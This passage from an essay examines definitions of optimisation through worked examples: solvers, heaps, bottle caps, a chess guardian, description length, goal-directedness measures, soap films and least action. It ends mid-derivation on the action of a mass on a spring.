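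Flint agreed that methods like the solver's would normally be called optimisation, and that his definition doesn't quite match that use. He defended the definition by saying that these methods are rare in practice and lack the property that interests him. For example, he said that Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, is so unstable that people mostly use iterative methods instead. This is an overstatement, since elimination with suitable reordering of the equations remains a standard method. He also said that the quadratic formula relies on a square root, which computers typically find by iteration.

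The objector replied that such iterations solve a *subproblem*. For example, the function x³/3 − x² − x has slope x² − 2x − 1, which is zero at 1 + √2 and at 1 − √2. The first is a local minimum. A program can find it by algebra and call Flint's routine for the square root. The routine's estimates of √2 start at 1 and 1.004 and steadily improve. But the routine is minimising (x² − 2)², not the cubic, and the program has no candidate for the cubic's minimum until it adds 1 at the end. The iteration inside the solver therefore doesn't make the solver as a whole iterative.

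Flint was interested in recovery from errors. He contrasted Gaussian elimination, where the error from a flipped bit carries through the remaining steps, with iterative methods that drive the error back to zero. But iteration isn't enough for recovery. Bisection, another way to find √2, starts with two ends, 1 and 2, tests the number halfway between them, and keeps whichever half must contain the answer. If someone overwrites the lower end with 1.5, every later midpoint is too high, so the upper end keeps moving down and the program converges on 1.5. Gradient descent recovers because it applies the same rule to whatever the current estimate is, while bisection relies on √2 lying between its two ends and never rechecks this.

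Self-correction is therefore a fairly special property, and Flint has good reason to study it. But it doesn't distinguish stepwise methods from one-step methods, and it would be odd to say that bisection doesn't optimise.

### A heap, a parallel search and a set of constraints

The objector listed several other cases that look like optimisation although nothing improves over time. One was a heap, which stores values in a tree so that each is at least as good as those directly below it. Suppose 9 is at the top, with 7 and 5 below it, then 3 and 6 below the 7, and 4 and 1 below the 5. The values improve along every path upwards, such as 3, 7, 9 or 4, 5, 9, so we could treat any one of these paths as if it were time. We can't do that with whole levels of the tree, because the 6 on the bottom level is greater than the 5 on the level above, and there is no natural way to say that one set of values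 is better than another.

A heap is more like the finished bicycle than the program. Only 80 of the 5,040 ways to place those seven numbers make a heap, so being a heap corresponds to about 6 bits. But the tree doesn't improve anything. If someone overwrites the 9 with a 2, the top stays wrong until a program repairs it. The example usefully shows that an order of improvement can exist without time, but it isn't a case of optimising without time.

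A parallel search is a better example. A thousand processors each compute f for a different value of x, and the computer then returns the x with the lowest result. The search takes time, but no candidate improves while it runs. This is about as pure a case as possible of what Abram Demski calls selection in *Selection vs Control*. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes selection as evaluating a number of candidates and then returning the best, and gives gradient descent as a central example and a thermostat as a central counter-example. A thermostat acts on the only room it has, bringing the temperature back if someone opens a window, and never compares candidate rooms.

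This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Flint's definition suits the thermostat very well but the parallel search rather badly, because nothing would correct an inflated score for a bad candidate before the search gave its answer. Gradient descent fits both ideas, so it is a persuasive first example but doesn't help us decide between them.

Constraint propagation, the last case, uses each constraint in turn to rule out possibilities. To find the largest whole number from 1 to 10 that is even, less than 8 and not divisible by 3, we can strike out the numbers that break each rule. Only 2 and 4 remain, so the answer is 4. The order of the rules makes no difference, and we never hold a poor answer that we then improve. The objector gives the simplex algorithm as an example of this kind, but it is a less convincing one. In its usual form, the algorithm moves from one corner of the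 allowed region to another without making the objective worse, so it is closer to gradient descent than to striking out numbers.

### Does every program have a basin and a target?

Another commenter argued that the algebraic solver satisfies Flint's definition after all. The solver runs on a physical computer and leaves its answer in an output register, a small piece of memory that could hold any value before the run. The basin is the set of all possible register values, and the target is a smaller set inside it, containing only the correct value. For a 64-bit register, the run takes 2^64 possible states to one.

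The objector first doubted that the target was a smaller part of the basin. If the problem is stored in memory too, different inputs lead to different answers, and the end states may be a different set from the starting states. The reply was that we can fix one function in the code, so that there is only one answer. If the inputs vary, we can define the basin as every pairing of an input with any output, and the target as the pairings in which the output is correct. If the program runs in a loop, it will also correct an output that someone overwrites, so one-step algebra can have the recovery that bisection lacks.

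The objector then made the stronger point that this argument works for any deterministic program that produces an output. A program that only writes 7 into the register also takes the 2^64 possible contents to one. The objector asked whether every program was therefore an optimiser. The other commenter answered "Pretty much, yes", adding that these were not particularly interesting optimisers. On this reading, the definition cannot rank gradient descent above a program that writes a fixed number, and if anything the fixed number is more optimised because it arrives sooner. The objector replied that a one-shot optimiser is an optimiser in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition ought to explain that sense.

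The objector has the stronger argument here. Counting the register's possible contents before and after a run can't distinguish a solver for x² − 14x from a program that always writes 7, because both do the same thing to the register. The count also depends on which variables we include in the state. Flint recommends enlarging the system to include more of the computer, but the program that always writes 7 runs on a physical computer too. To see a difference, we have to change the problem. If we replace x² − 14x with x² − 6x, the solver writes 3, while the other program still writes 7.

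This is close to Flint's retargetability, since a small change to two stored digits gives the solver a new target. But retargetability isn't quite enough, because a program that adds up the digits in the formula would also write a different number after the change, just not the minimum. The output has to change to the new function's minimum.

Another commenter proposed to end the argument by using two terms. A *maximiser* would find the highest value of a function "timelessly", and an *optimiser* would take an initial state and find a better one. A program that gets stuck at a local maximum could therefore still be an optimiser, though it would fail as a maximiser. The commenter considered calling an optimiser an "improver" instead, but thought fewer people would understand the word.

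The proposal distinguishes whether an answer is the best from whether a process made things better, two questions that are easy to confuse. But "timelessly" doesn't fit the algebraic solver, which takes time to find the minimum even though its answers don't improve along the way. The proposal also conflicts with established usage, because Osborne uses "maximizer" for the point x* itself, which doesn't find anything. The commenter's terms are useful in conversation, but they don't answer the objector's question of what makes the one-step solver different from a program that writes 7.

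### An ordering or a dependence in place of time

If improvement over time is too narrow a requirement, something else has to connect the better states with the worse ones, and one candidate is a more general kind of ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization* defines optimisation using two orderings, one over the states of the system and one over times. The ordering over times requires only that some moments come before others, so time doesn't have to be measured in seconds or divided into equal steps.

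We can therefore try another ordering in its place. Suppose we have a set of positions with a *partial order*, which means that in some pairs one position comes before the other, while other pairs may have no order. We count the arrangement as improving if, whenever position i comes before position j, the state at j ranks at least as high as the state at i, and for at least one such pair it ranks higher. The gradient descent program, started at 1, satisfies this with its passes as the positions. The heap satisfies it with places in the tree as the positions, where a lower place comes before any place on the path above it. The places that hold 6 and 5 are on different branches, so neither comes before the other and it doesn't matter which value is larger.

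But the condition becomes empty if we can choose the order freely. Any set of numbers satisfies it if we sort them from smallest to largest and call that the order. The heap avoids this because its tree is fixed before anyone puts values in it, and most ways of filling the tree fail the condition. So anyone who uses a partial order has to say where it comes from, independently of the ranking. Even then, the condition describes a pattern and not what produced it, since someone could fill the heap correctly by luck.

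Causal dependence is closer to what the objector wanted. We compare runs with different problems, rather than earlier and later states in one run. Take a class of functions F, and write s(f) for the answer the system gives when the problem is f. The system optimises over F if s(f) is the best point of f for every f in F, and if the answer changes *because* the function does. The quadratic solver passes this test for all quadratics with a positive a. Gradient descent also passes, to within its precision, on functions where its steps are small enough. The program that writes 7 passes only for functions whose minimum is at 7.

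A printed table of quadratics and their minima shows why the word "because" matters here. Every row is correct, so as a list of pairs the table is as good as the solver. But if we change x² − 14x to x² − 6x in pen, the 7 beside it stays a 7, whereas the solver would now give 3. The solver carries out the optimisation, while the table only records optimisation that somebody else did.

This condition doesn't require improvement over time, but it still depends on laws. We need to know how the calculator works to know what it would show for a different function. Any real calculator also takes a moment to respond, because in practice causes precede their effects. The condition is easy to satisfy when the problem is easy. For example, the minimum of (x − b)² is at b, so a device that just copies its input optimises perfectly over that class of functions. Perhaps we should accept this and say that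 a more interesting optimiser handles a wider and harder class. The reviewer of Flint's post similarly describes an agent as something that can steer a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in.

We also can't reliably test for dependence by removing the supposed optimiser and seeing whether the result gets worse. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player who is trying to win while, unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them. If the player starts making terrible moves or vanishes, Shin takes over and plays better. Removing the player therefore makes a win *more* likely, even though the player was trying to win. Such counterexamples are named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used cases with a hidden backup to argue about moral responsibility.

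The same could happen with two solvers if the better one is set to start when the first is deleted. We'd get the right verdict by disconnecting the backup and then changing the function given to the first solver. But we'd have to decide which parts of the world to hold fixed during the test, and the definition doesn't specify them.

### Optimisation as a shorter description

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) offers a definition that needs no trajectory. It uses the state of the world, x, a setting, θ, which the optimiser can change, and a fixed model, M. P(x | θ) is the probability of x under that setting, and M gives every state a probability M(x).

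The model serves as a code. In information theory, the best code for a given set of probabilities uses about −log2 M(x) bits to describe the state x, so probable states get short descriptions and improbable ones get long descriptions. An optimiser takes a setting θ and returns a setting θ* with

Σ P(x | θ*) · (−log2 M(x)) ≤ Σ P(x | θ) · (−log2 M(x)),

where the sums run over all states. The two sides are equal only if θ was already as good as any setting could be. In words, the optimiser changes the setting so that the world takes fewer bits to describe on average, in a code that we chose beforehand.

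It may seem odd that this has anything to do with getting what one wants. The connection comes from choosing M to suit the goal. Suppose a utility function u(x) gives each state a score, and there are finitely many states. Pick any positive number α and let

M(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives −log2 M(x) = log2 Z − αu(x), and averaging over the states gives

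expected bits = log2 Z − α × expected utility.

Neither Z nor α depends on θ, so the setting with the fewest expected bits is also the setting with the highest expected utility. Conversely, if we start with a model M that gives every state a nonzero probability, we can define u(x) as log2 M(x), and minimising the expected number of bits then maximises expected utility.

Suppose an engineer can run a solver in a careful mode or a quick one. The answer is either right, with utility 1, or wrong, with utility 0. If α = 2, the weights are 4 and 1, so M assigns probability 0.8 to a right answer and 0.2 to a wrong one. A right answer then takes 0.32 bits to describe, and a wrong answer takes 2.32 bits.

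| Setting | Chance of a right answer | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.32 |

Changing from quick to careful adds 0.4 to expected utility and saves 0.8 bits, which is α times as much.

Wentworth also describes optimisation as making the world look like the model, but that is the whole aim only when the entropy of the outcome is the same for every setting. The expected bits are the sum of this entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from those of M. A setting that gave right answers exactly 80 per cent of the time would match M perfectly and have zero divergence. It would still require 0.72 bits, all from entropy, so it is worse than the careful setting.

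Wentworth has a trick for making the entropy the same in both modes. Suppose a spinner that is right nine times in ten determines the answer in careful mode, and a fair coin determines it in quick mode. We use both devices in either mode and record both results as part of the state, so the entropy is always about 1.47 bits. If M assigns equal probability to all the extra results, each mode needs 2 more bits than before. The difference between the modes is still 0.8 bits, but it now comes entirely from the divergence.

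The equivalence holds for finitely many states, but the number of bits saved depends on the scale factor α. A commenter called localdeity imagines a world of 2^100 states in which someone dislikes a randomly chosen quarter and likes the rest equally. Getting the world into a liked state only narrows it from 100 bits to about 99.58, however much the person cares. This is a fair objection to the title, which suggests that optimised worlds are simple, but not to the derivation, which counts bits in a code designed around the person's preferences. In that code, a liked state takes 2 bits fewer than a disliked one when α = 2, and 20 fewer when α = 20. Absolute optimisation is different because we can't rescale its bits once we've chosen a reference distribution.

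Utilities with no upper limit cause a separate problem. If someone values each extra paperclip equally and there could be any number of them, Z is infinite and M isn't a proper probability distribution. Wentworth leaves out Z and keeps only differences in description length, so a world with five paperclips takes 3α fewer bits to describe than a world with two.

This definition handles the disputed solver well, because θ can be the content of the output register, and a good θ* can come from a thousand small steps or from one line of algebra. The post mentions that an iterative method would apply the definition one step at a time. A program that writes 7 also qualifies if 7 happens to do well under M, so we have to fix M before looking at what the program does, or we would again be choosing the target after the event.

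The definition needs P(x | θ), which describes how the world depends on the setting. Wentworth allows this to be either an ordinary conditional probability or the result of an intervention, and the choice makes a large difference. A high reading on a barometer makes dry weather more probable, so if dry weather has the short description, a conditional probability favours a high reading. But pushing the needle up by hand won't stop the rain. To say that changing θ *brings about* the better state, we need the probabilities under intervention, and those depend on the causal laws of the world.

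The definition also requires that θ could have been set differently. In the example, 0.52 bits is a good result only because the quick setting would have given 1.32. If the careful setting were the only one, the optimiser could return it unchanged, and the inequality would hold for every model M. Taken literally, the definition would then make this fixed arrangement perfectly optimised for both right and wrong answers.

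## A capped bottle and other systems that stay where they are

Two systems that never change may still differ in how they would respond to a disturbance. Consider a bottle of water with its cap screwed on, a ball lying at the bottom of a valley, and a chessboard with a guardian beside it whose only aim is to keep the position as it is. A day's film of the water, the ball or the chess pieces would show no change. But if we push the ball aside, it rolls back. If we pour some of the water onto the table, it stays there. If we reach for a chess piece, the guardian stops our hand.

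### Why the bottle cap is a problem

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, made the bottle cap a standard test case in 2018, crediting the example to a conversation with Abram Demski. He was arguing against definitions that say a system is optimising for a goal if the goal is achieved to a higher degree than it would be if the system didn't exist or had its parts randomly scrambled. He restates this type of definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

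The cap easily passes this test, because without it, or with a hole in it, the water would sooner or later spill or evaporate. Filan still thinks the cap is not optimising. It is just a rigid object, and the optimising happened earlier, when someone who wanted water to stay in bottles designed the cap.

Filan admits that the bottle cap example isn't decisive. A defender could add that something is an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. So he gives a second example, his liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would earn nothing, and there is little else it could do to make him much richer, but he doesn't think it is optimising his bank balance. One commenter suggested that the definition picks out things downstream of an optimiser, since both the cap and the liver come from processes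 that shaped them. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns.

Dovetail also lists the capped bottle as a difficult case. Its description of optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space shows why. Two water molecules, each either inside or outside the bottle, have four possible states. If both start inside an open bottle, all four states are possible a day later, but if the bottle is capped, only one is. The cap has narrowed the future from four states to one, and each extra molecule doubles that ratio. Yet Dovetail wouldn't call the cap an optimiser, or the capped bottle an optimising system.

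One possible solution is to define an optimiser by what happens inside it. *Selection vs Control* quotes a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which says that an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The cap runs no such search, so it isn't an optimiser, although somebody has optimised it. Demski objects that this definition also excludes things much more powerful than the cap. It would exclude a thermostat, for example, and would include the guardian only if the guardian chose its moves by searching. Filan also wants a definition based on internal details, ideally one that someone could check by reading a program without running it. In a later review of his own argument, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

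### Flint's answer and the guardian

Flint's definition requires a basin larger than the target set, which excludes the cap without any need to examine its internals. In *The ground of optimization*, he takes the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle as both the basin and the target. The water stays in this set but doesn't move into it from a larger one. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together but didn't reach that condition from a wider range of others. He adds that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. He regards this as the same point, because if molecules did return, the basin would include arrangements with some water outside.

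The ball meets Flint's definition even when it is at rest, because he classifies the whole system of ball and valley by where it would go from each starting point, and that doesn't depend on whether the ball is currently moving. In the comments, he suggests measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target relative to the basin. In bits, as log2 of basin size over target size, the seven-notch groove scores log2(7/1), or about 2.8, and the two-molecule bottle scores log2(1/1), or 0.

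Dovetail's definition gives a different result for the resting ball because it requires a trajectory that goes up an ordering, and the ball's trajectory is flat. Dovetail accepts that a ball rolling into an attractor is optimising, but calls such cases boring and thinks agents are the more interesting class.

Flint's verdict on the ordinary cap stays the same if we choose the basin differently. One critic points out that we could start with every arrangement of the water inside and outside the bottle, and check whether the water moves into the target. The critic is right that the behaviour of the water should decide the matter, and with an ordinary cap the water doesn't move into the target. With a cap that lets molecules in but never out, all the water in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle, and our two-molecule version would score 2 bits. The second law of thermodynamics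 rules out such a cap unless something powers it, but we can imagine a world that allows it.

The guardian is a more serious problem. The commenter who proposed it describes a highly capable AI that wants to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, but doesn't care about the position once something has disturbed it. It might fight off a burglar, but it would leave a fallen piece where it lay. The target and the basin are the same set, the states in which the position is intact. So the guardian fails Flint's test for the same reason as the cap, and the commenter thinks this needlessly rules out the goal of maintaining a status quo.

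Flint could reply that the chess position is only part of the state. Suppose the state also records whether a hand is near the board. The guardian then takes "intact, hand near" to "intact, no hand", and leaves "intact, no hand" as it is. Two starting states lead to one, so the basin is larger than the target. But the same reasoning applies to the cap. If someone knocks the bottle over, it rolls and stops with the water still inside, so "full and rolling" and "full and still" both lead to "full and still". Adding detail to the state therefore makes both the guardian and the cap count as optimising systems, when neither did under the sparser description.

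We could try to distinguish them by the range of conditions they can cope with, as Flint does when he treats robustness as a matter of degree. A commenter on Filan's argument imagines a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which humans could never remove from its bottle, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. Another commenter asks how to count circumstances, since a boulder outperforms a person in plenty of realistic ones. A steel box bolted over the chessboard might well protect the position better than the guardian, although it is as passive as the cap. Robustness matters, but it doesn't capture the difference between the guardian and the box.

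### How many bits is a cap worth?

Anything that stays where it is, like the bicycle in the shed, has zero relative optimisation. We can instead use a *counterfactual* measure, which takes the score of the bottle's actual state and subtracts the score of the state it would be in at the same moment without the cap. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly compares what happens with what would happen by default.

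Suppose we leave a bottle of water on the table of a moving train for a month and distinguish only two outcomes: the water is still there or it is gone. Without a cap, the water would still be there one time in 1,024. The capped bottle keeps its water, so it scores −log2(1/1,024), or 10 bits. If the water had gone, the score would be 0, since every outcome is at least that good. If an action's result is uncertain, its score is the average over the possible results, so fitting a cap that holds nine times in ten scores 9 bits.

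The relative optimisation over the month, which compares the bottle with its own past, is 10 − 10 = 0. The counterfactual figure, which compares it with an open bottle, is 10 − 0 = 10 if the open bottle would have lost its water. Both are correct because they make different comparisons, though an open bottle is only one possible baseline for the second.

| Baseline | Chance that the water stays | Score of the cap |
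|---|---|---|
| An open bottle | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A cap picked at random from a tray where half of them fit | about 1 in 2 | about 1 bit |
| The capped bottle, with nobody touching it | 1 | 0 bits |
| A bottle that a machine recaps at once if the cap is missing | 1 | 0 bits |

The same cap on the same bottle can score anywhere from 0 to 10 bits. The comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* show why it is hard to measure optimisation without a baseline. One commenter imagines a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue unbroken or break in one of a huge number of ways. If each outcome counts equally and "unbroken" ranks highest, then anything seems to be an extremely strong optimiser for keeping the laws of physics unbroken. The commenter recommends measuring against what would happen with no optimiser, or against a fixed distribution over the things that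 could be in its place. These two baselines are the first two rows of the table, and their results differ by 9 bits.

Another exchange there concerns a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks the room would be tidy without it only one time in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits. A critic finds it strange that a measure of what the robot does should depend on worlds that somebody imagines. The reply is that we can replace the imagined world with a controlled experiment, by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one of them. This answers the worry about minds well, but we still have to choose the control. For the bottle, we could put a few thousand open bottles on trains and count how many keep their water, or we could use bottles with random caps or bottles next to a recapping machine.

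Even with a fixed baseline, the number of bits doesn't distinguish the cap from the guardian. If a toddler in the room would leave the chess position intact only one time in 1,024 without the guardian, the guardian scores 10 bits, the same as the cap on the train. On a quiet night in a locked room, the position would survive anyway, so the guardian scores 0, although it would have stopped any hand that came near. The counterfactual measure only compares outcomes with and without the guardian in the same circumstances. To find out how the guardian responds to disturbances, we need to leave it in place and vary the circumstances.

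A stronger guardian in the next room also brings the score to 0, much as the Go master in Filan's later example makes the player's removal harmless or even helpful. One reply to Filan disputes that example, arguing that if the player wanted their side to win by any means, they optimised poorly by not letting the master play. If they wanted to win by themselves, the reply says, they may have been optimising well for that different goal. This is a fair point about the player, who can have either aim, but the guardian is equally good at stopping hands with or without a backup, and the score of 0 doesn't reflect that skill.

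These difficulties don't prove that a good measure is impossible, but *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up from August 2023, presents evidence that it may not be fruitful to look for a theory of optimisation modelled on Claude Shannon's information theory.

### Changing the problem instead of removing the solver

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that leaves the system in place. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The test uses a causal model, which shows how variables depend on one another and what would happen if someone set one of them by hand. We change the link between the system's actions and their results, then check whether the system's rule for acting changes too.

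If someone swaps the wires to the guardian's arms, so that the command for "left" now moves the right arm, a guardian capable of discovering the swap will start sending the opposite commands. A simple thermostat with its heating and cooling wires swapped will send the same commands as before, and so cool a room that is already too cold. It responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its actions do. The ball is similar, since it returns after a push but has no way to keep to the lowest point if someone turns the valley into a hill. The cap responds in neither way, and keeps the same shape whatever happens to the bottle, until something breaks it.

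Whether a system passes the test depends on where we draw its boundary. If bottle makers changed the thread on their bottles, the cap on our bottle would stay as it is, but the cap factory would soon make different caps. So the cap and the factory together would pass the test that the cap alone fails. This fits Filan's view that whoever designed the cap did the optimising.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. For each average level of success at a given goal, we find the most random way of acting that achieves it. We then choose the one that best predicts what the system does, and MEG is how much better it predicts than chance.

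A small version shows what this adds. A hand reaches for the board from the left or the right, with equal probability, and the guardian can block one side. The goal is to block the hand. If the guardian always chooses the correct side, the assumption that it always succeeds predicts every choice with probability 1, whereas chance gives 1/2. The difference is log2(1) − log2(1/2), or 1 bit. If we replace the guardian with a bar fixed on the left, the bar blocks half the hands. A prediction that it will match the hand with probability q scores, on average,

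½ log2 q + ½ log2(1 − q) + 1,

which is at most 0, when q is 1/2. The bar therefore scores 0 bits, although it does protect the board half the time.

The cap can still count as an optimiser if we describe it carelessly. If we treat "shut" and "open" as two choices for the cap, and keeping the water in as the goal, a cap that is always shut gets the full 1 bit. If we say the cap has no choices, it gets 0. The score depends on what we count as a choice, much as the counterfactual score depended on the baseline. The test in *Discovering Agents* helps exclude the cap, because the cap wouldn't open even if opening it were the way to keep the water in.

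Neither the example with the hand nor the one with the swapped wires requires measuring time. The calculation uses the side the hand comes from, the side the guardian blocks, and how the second depends on the first. MacDermott and colleagues also define their measure for Markov decision processes, which proceed in steps, so it can include time when needed. Both approaches do require facts about cases that may never occur.

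We also have to choose which cases to consider. In another example from the replies to Filan, Alice has lived her whole life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Judged only by the results, she is optimising for the destruction of paintings. If we consider every situation in which a person might have evidence like hers, pressing the button would usually create paintings, which gives a much more sensible account of her goal. But we then have to decide how probable each situation is. If we use one set of probabilities for everyone, people who reason from different ones will look foolish, and if we use Alice's own, we first have to find out what they are.

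### A tendency that never shows

The guardian isn't completely still, because it has to watch the board, and its circuits are active even when the pieces don't move. A simpler protector avoids this. Suppose a tripwire runs around the chessboard, and touching it releases a spring that drops a steel lid over the pieces. If nobody touches the wire, neither the pieces nor the protector will move. A second board has the same wire and lid, but its spring is broken. Films of the two boards would look identical as long as nobody touched either wire, but only the first board would protect its position if someone did.

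Philosophers call such properties *dispositions*. A glass, for example, can be fragile without ever breaking. Flint's "tendency" is also a disposition, which is why the resting ball can belong to an optimising system. We can distinguish the first board from the second, or the ball in the valley from a ball on a level table, without either system changing, as long as we know what would happen if something changed.

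Someone could object that a disposition to optimise isn't optimising, just as a parked car isn't driving. This usage is reasonable, and Dovetail's definition has the same consequence. But on this usage, a thermostat would stop optimising whenever the room reached the right temperature, and a guardian so formidable that nobody dared to approach the board would never optimise at all. We can avoid most of the dispute by saying that the resting ball is part of an optimising system but isn't currently moving towards anything.

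The law matters more on the dispositional view than when we score a photograph by its rarity. To say that a lid would drop, we need a law that covers states the system may never enter. Under a law that never changes any state, a piece that someone moved would stay where they put it. Given the law, a single complete state may be enough to work out the disposition. An engineer who knows how steel behaves can inspect the two springs and say which board is safe without touching either wire. This is close to what Filan wanted from reading a program without running it, but the engineer also relies on knowledge of steel that inspecting the springs doesn't provide.

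## A soap film and the path of least action

Unlike the lid, the tripwire and the guardian's aim, the shape of a soap film has no designer. Yet people commonly describe it as the surface of least area, and a moving particle's path as the path of least action. Both descriptions sound like optimisation, though neither mentions a search or an improvement over time. Taken at face value, they suggest that physics contains static optimisation.

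### Four pegs and two films

Two parallel glass plates are joined by four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 1.2 units wide and 1 unit high. If we dip the plates in soapy water and lift them out, a film stretches between the pegs, with its walls at right angles to the glass. Through the glass, the film looks like a network of lines. Every wall spans the same gap between the plates, so the film's area is the length of the network times that gap. The film with the least area therefore has the shortest network, as *Solving the brachistochrone and other variational problems with soap films* (2010) points out. Surface tension gives each unit of area the same energy, so a shorter network also has less energy.

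Suppose the network has a horizontal strut in the middle and two arms running from each end of the strut to the nearest pegs. Let t be the horizontal distance from each end of the strut to the pegs on its side. The strut is then 1.2 − 2t long, and by Pythagoras each of the four arms is √(t² + 0.25) long, so the total is

L(t) = 1.2 − 2t + 4√(t² + 0.25).

The slope of L is −2 + 4t/√(t² + 0.25), which is zero when each arm is twice as long as t. This happens at t ≈ 0.289, where the arms meet the strut at 120° and the total length is 1.2 + √3, or about 2.93. The strut could also be vertical, in which case the same calculation with the two sides exchanged gives a total length of 1 + 1.2√3, or about 3.08.

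Both networks are local minima. Each line pulls on a junction with the same force, and three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart. For a given pattern of connections, the total length is a convex function of the positions of the junctions, so the point where the pulls cancel is the best one for that pattern. *Steiner trees and soap bubbles* (2020) explains why every added junction in a shortest network has this 120° form. (Its printed formula for a rectangle has the sides the wrong way round, and for our pegs it gives the length of the longer film.)

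A film with a vertical strut is about 5 per cent longer than the shortest network, but it cannot reach that network through small changes that each shorten it. The strut would first have to shrink to a point, and the shortest network in which all four arms meet at a point is the two diagonals, with a total length of about 3.12. The film would therefore have to become about 1.5 per cent longer before it could become shorter, and on an undisturbed table nothing supplies the energy needed.

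*The Steiner Minimal Tree* (ThatsMaths, 2015) describes how the network we get can depend on what we did to the frame earlier. If we start with a tall rectangle, whose shortest network has a vertical strut, and gradually flatten it until it is 1.2 wide and 1 high, the strut stays vertical. It disappears only when the width reaches √3 times the height, and the film then jumps to the other pattern. *Soap Film Has Memory* (Physical Review Focus) reports the same effect, measured in a triangular prism frame. As Nicolas Vandewalle and colleagues reduced the frame's height, the film changed shape when the height was 0.44 of the base. As they increased it again, the film changed back only at 0.52.

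### Aaronson's trials

Finding the shortest network connecting many points is NP-hard. In the worst cases, the time that every known exact method needs grows explosively with the number of points, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. But dipping two plates in soapy water takes a moment. Bringsjord and Taylor, in *P=NP* (2004), argued that the film solves the problem quickly and that ordinary computers can simulate classical physics efficiently, so computers must be able to solve all such problems efficiently too.

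In an online discussion of that paper, one person offered a gentleman's bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which the film failed to form the shortest network. Scott Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), reports that he couldn't find one, so he ran the experiment himself. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, cut thin copper rods into one-inch pegs, attached them with suction cups and dipped everything in a tub of soapy water. He positioned the pegs according to standard test problems with three to seven points.

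With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. It did so less reliably with more pegs, and dipping the same arrangement again could give an entirely different network. Some films failed to connect all the pegs. Others contained a small closed triangle, which can't be part of a shortest network because one side of a loop is always unnecessary. Sometimes the film started in a poor shape and slowly improved, which could take around ten seconds even with four or five pegs. Aaronson compares a film in a longer network to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could reach a lower place by first rolling up, but doesn't.

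Aaronson gives no counts, and he allows that sceptics could blame his hands or badly placed pegs for some of the failures. Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) support him with more careful measurements in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*. They put six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. If neighbouring pins are one unit apart, the shortest network runs along five of the six sides and has length 5. Very thin pins also gave stable films of lengths 5.20 and 5.29. With pins 0.8 millimetres thick, the most common film had length 1 + √19, or about 5.36, which is 7 per cent longer than the shortest network. They suspect that the thickness of the pins helped to hold such films in place, and they found that the result also depended on how they drew the plates out of the liquid.

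### The shape and the settling

"This network is a local minimum of length" is a statement that doesn't involve time. It compares one shape with others, and is just as true of the same network drawn in ink. But unlike the drawing, a soap film springs back when we press it slightly, as *Touching Soap Films* notes, and adjusts when we move a peg. It does both because surface tension pulls it towards shorter shapes and friction in the liquid takes away the energy of its motion. Without that friction, the film would keep swinging past the minimum.

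So the film and its pegs are an optimising system by Flint's definition, with one basin around each network. The drawing is at most optimised, not an optimising system. The film is not quite the solver that Bringsjord and Taylor needed. It responds when someone changes the problem, but the network it forms also depends on its starting shape.

The ordering also comes from physics. We can choose to rank ink drawings by length, but we rank films by length because their energy increases with their area. If a liquid's films lost energy by spreading, a film placed on our 2.93 network, with the same pegs, would leave it after the slightest disturbance. The network would still be a local minimum of length, but that time-free fact would no longer explain why anything stays where it is.

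### Why least action is not always least

The principle of least action seems to do without any settling, because it applies to a particle's complete path. For a particle of mass m, let K be its kinetic energy, ½mv², and let U be its potential energy, which depends on where it is. The *action* of a path is K − U added up over time:

S = ∫ (K − U) dt.

We fix where and when the path starts and ends, then compare the actual path with all the slightly different paths that have the same start and end. The principle, in the form that Butterfield (2004) calls Hamilton's Principle in *Between Laws and Models*, is that the actual path makes S *stationary*. If we alter the path by a small amount ε, no part of the change in S is proportional to ε, though parts may be proportional to ε² or higher powers. The height of a landscape is stationary in the same sense at the bottom of a valley, the top of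 a hill and a mountain pass.

Sometimes the action really is a minimum. Suppose a one-kilogram puck slides two metres across smooth ice in two seconds. At a steady speed, its action is 1 joule-second. If it covered the first metre in 0.5 seconds and the next in 1.5 seconds, its action would be 1.33 joule-seconds. Every other uneven schedule also gives a larger action than the steady one.

A mass on a spring is different, even when it does nothing. Suppose it rests at the middle from time 0 to time τ. Its kinetic and potential energies are both zero throughout, so its action is zero. Compare this with an imagined path that leaves the middle, swings out a distance A and returns at time τ, following x = A sin(πt/τ). If ω is 2π divided by the spring's natural period, the action of this path is

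S = (mA²τ/4) × [(π/τ)² − ω²].

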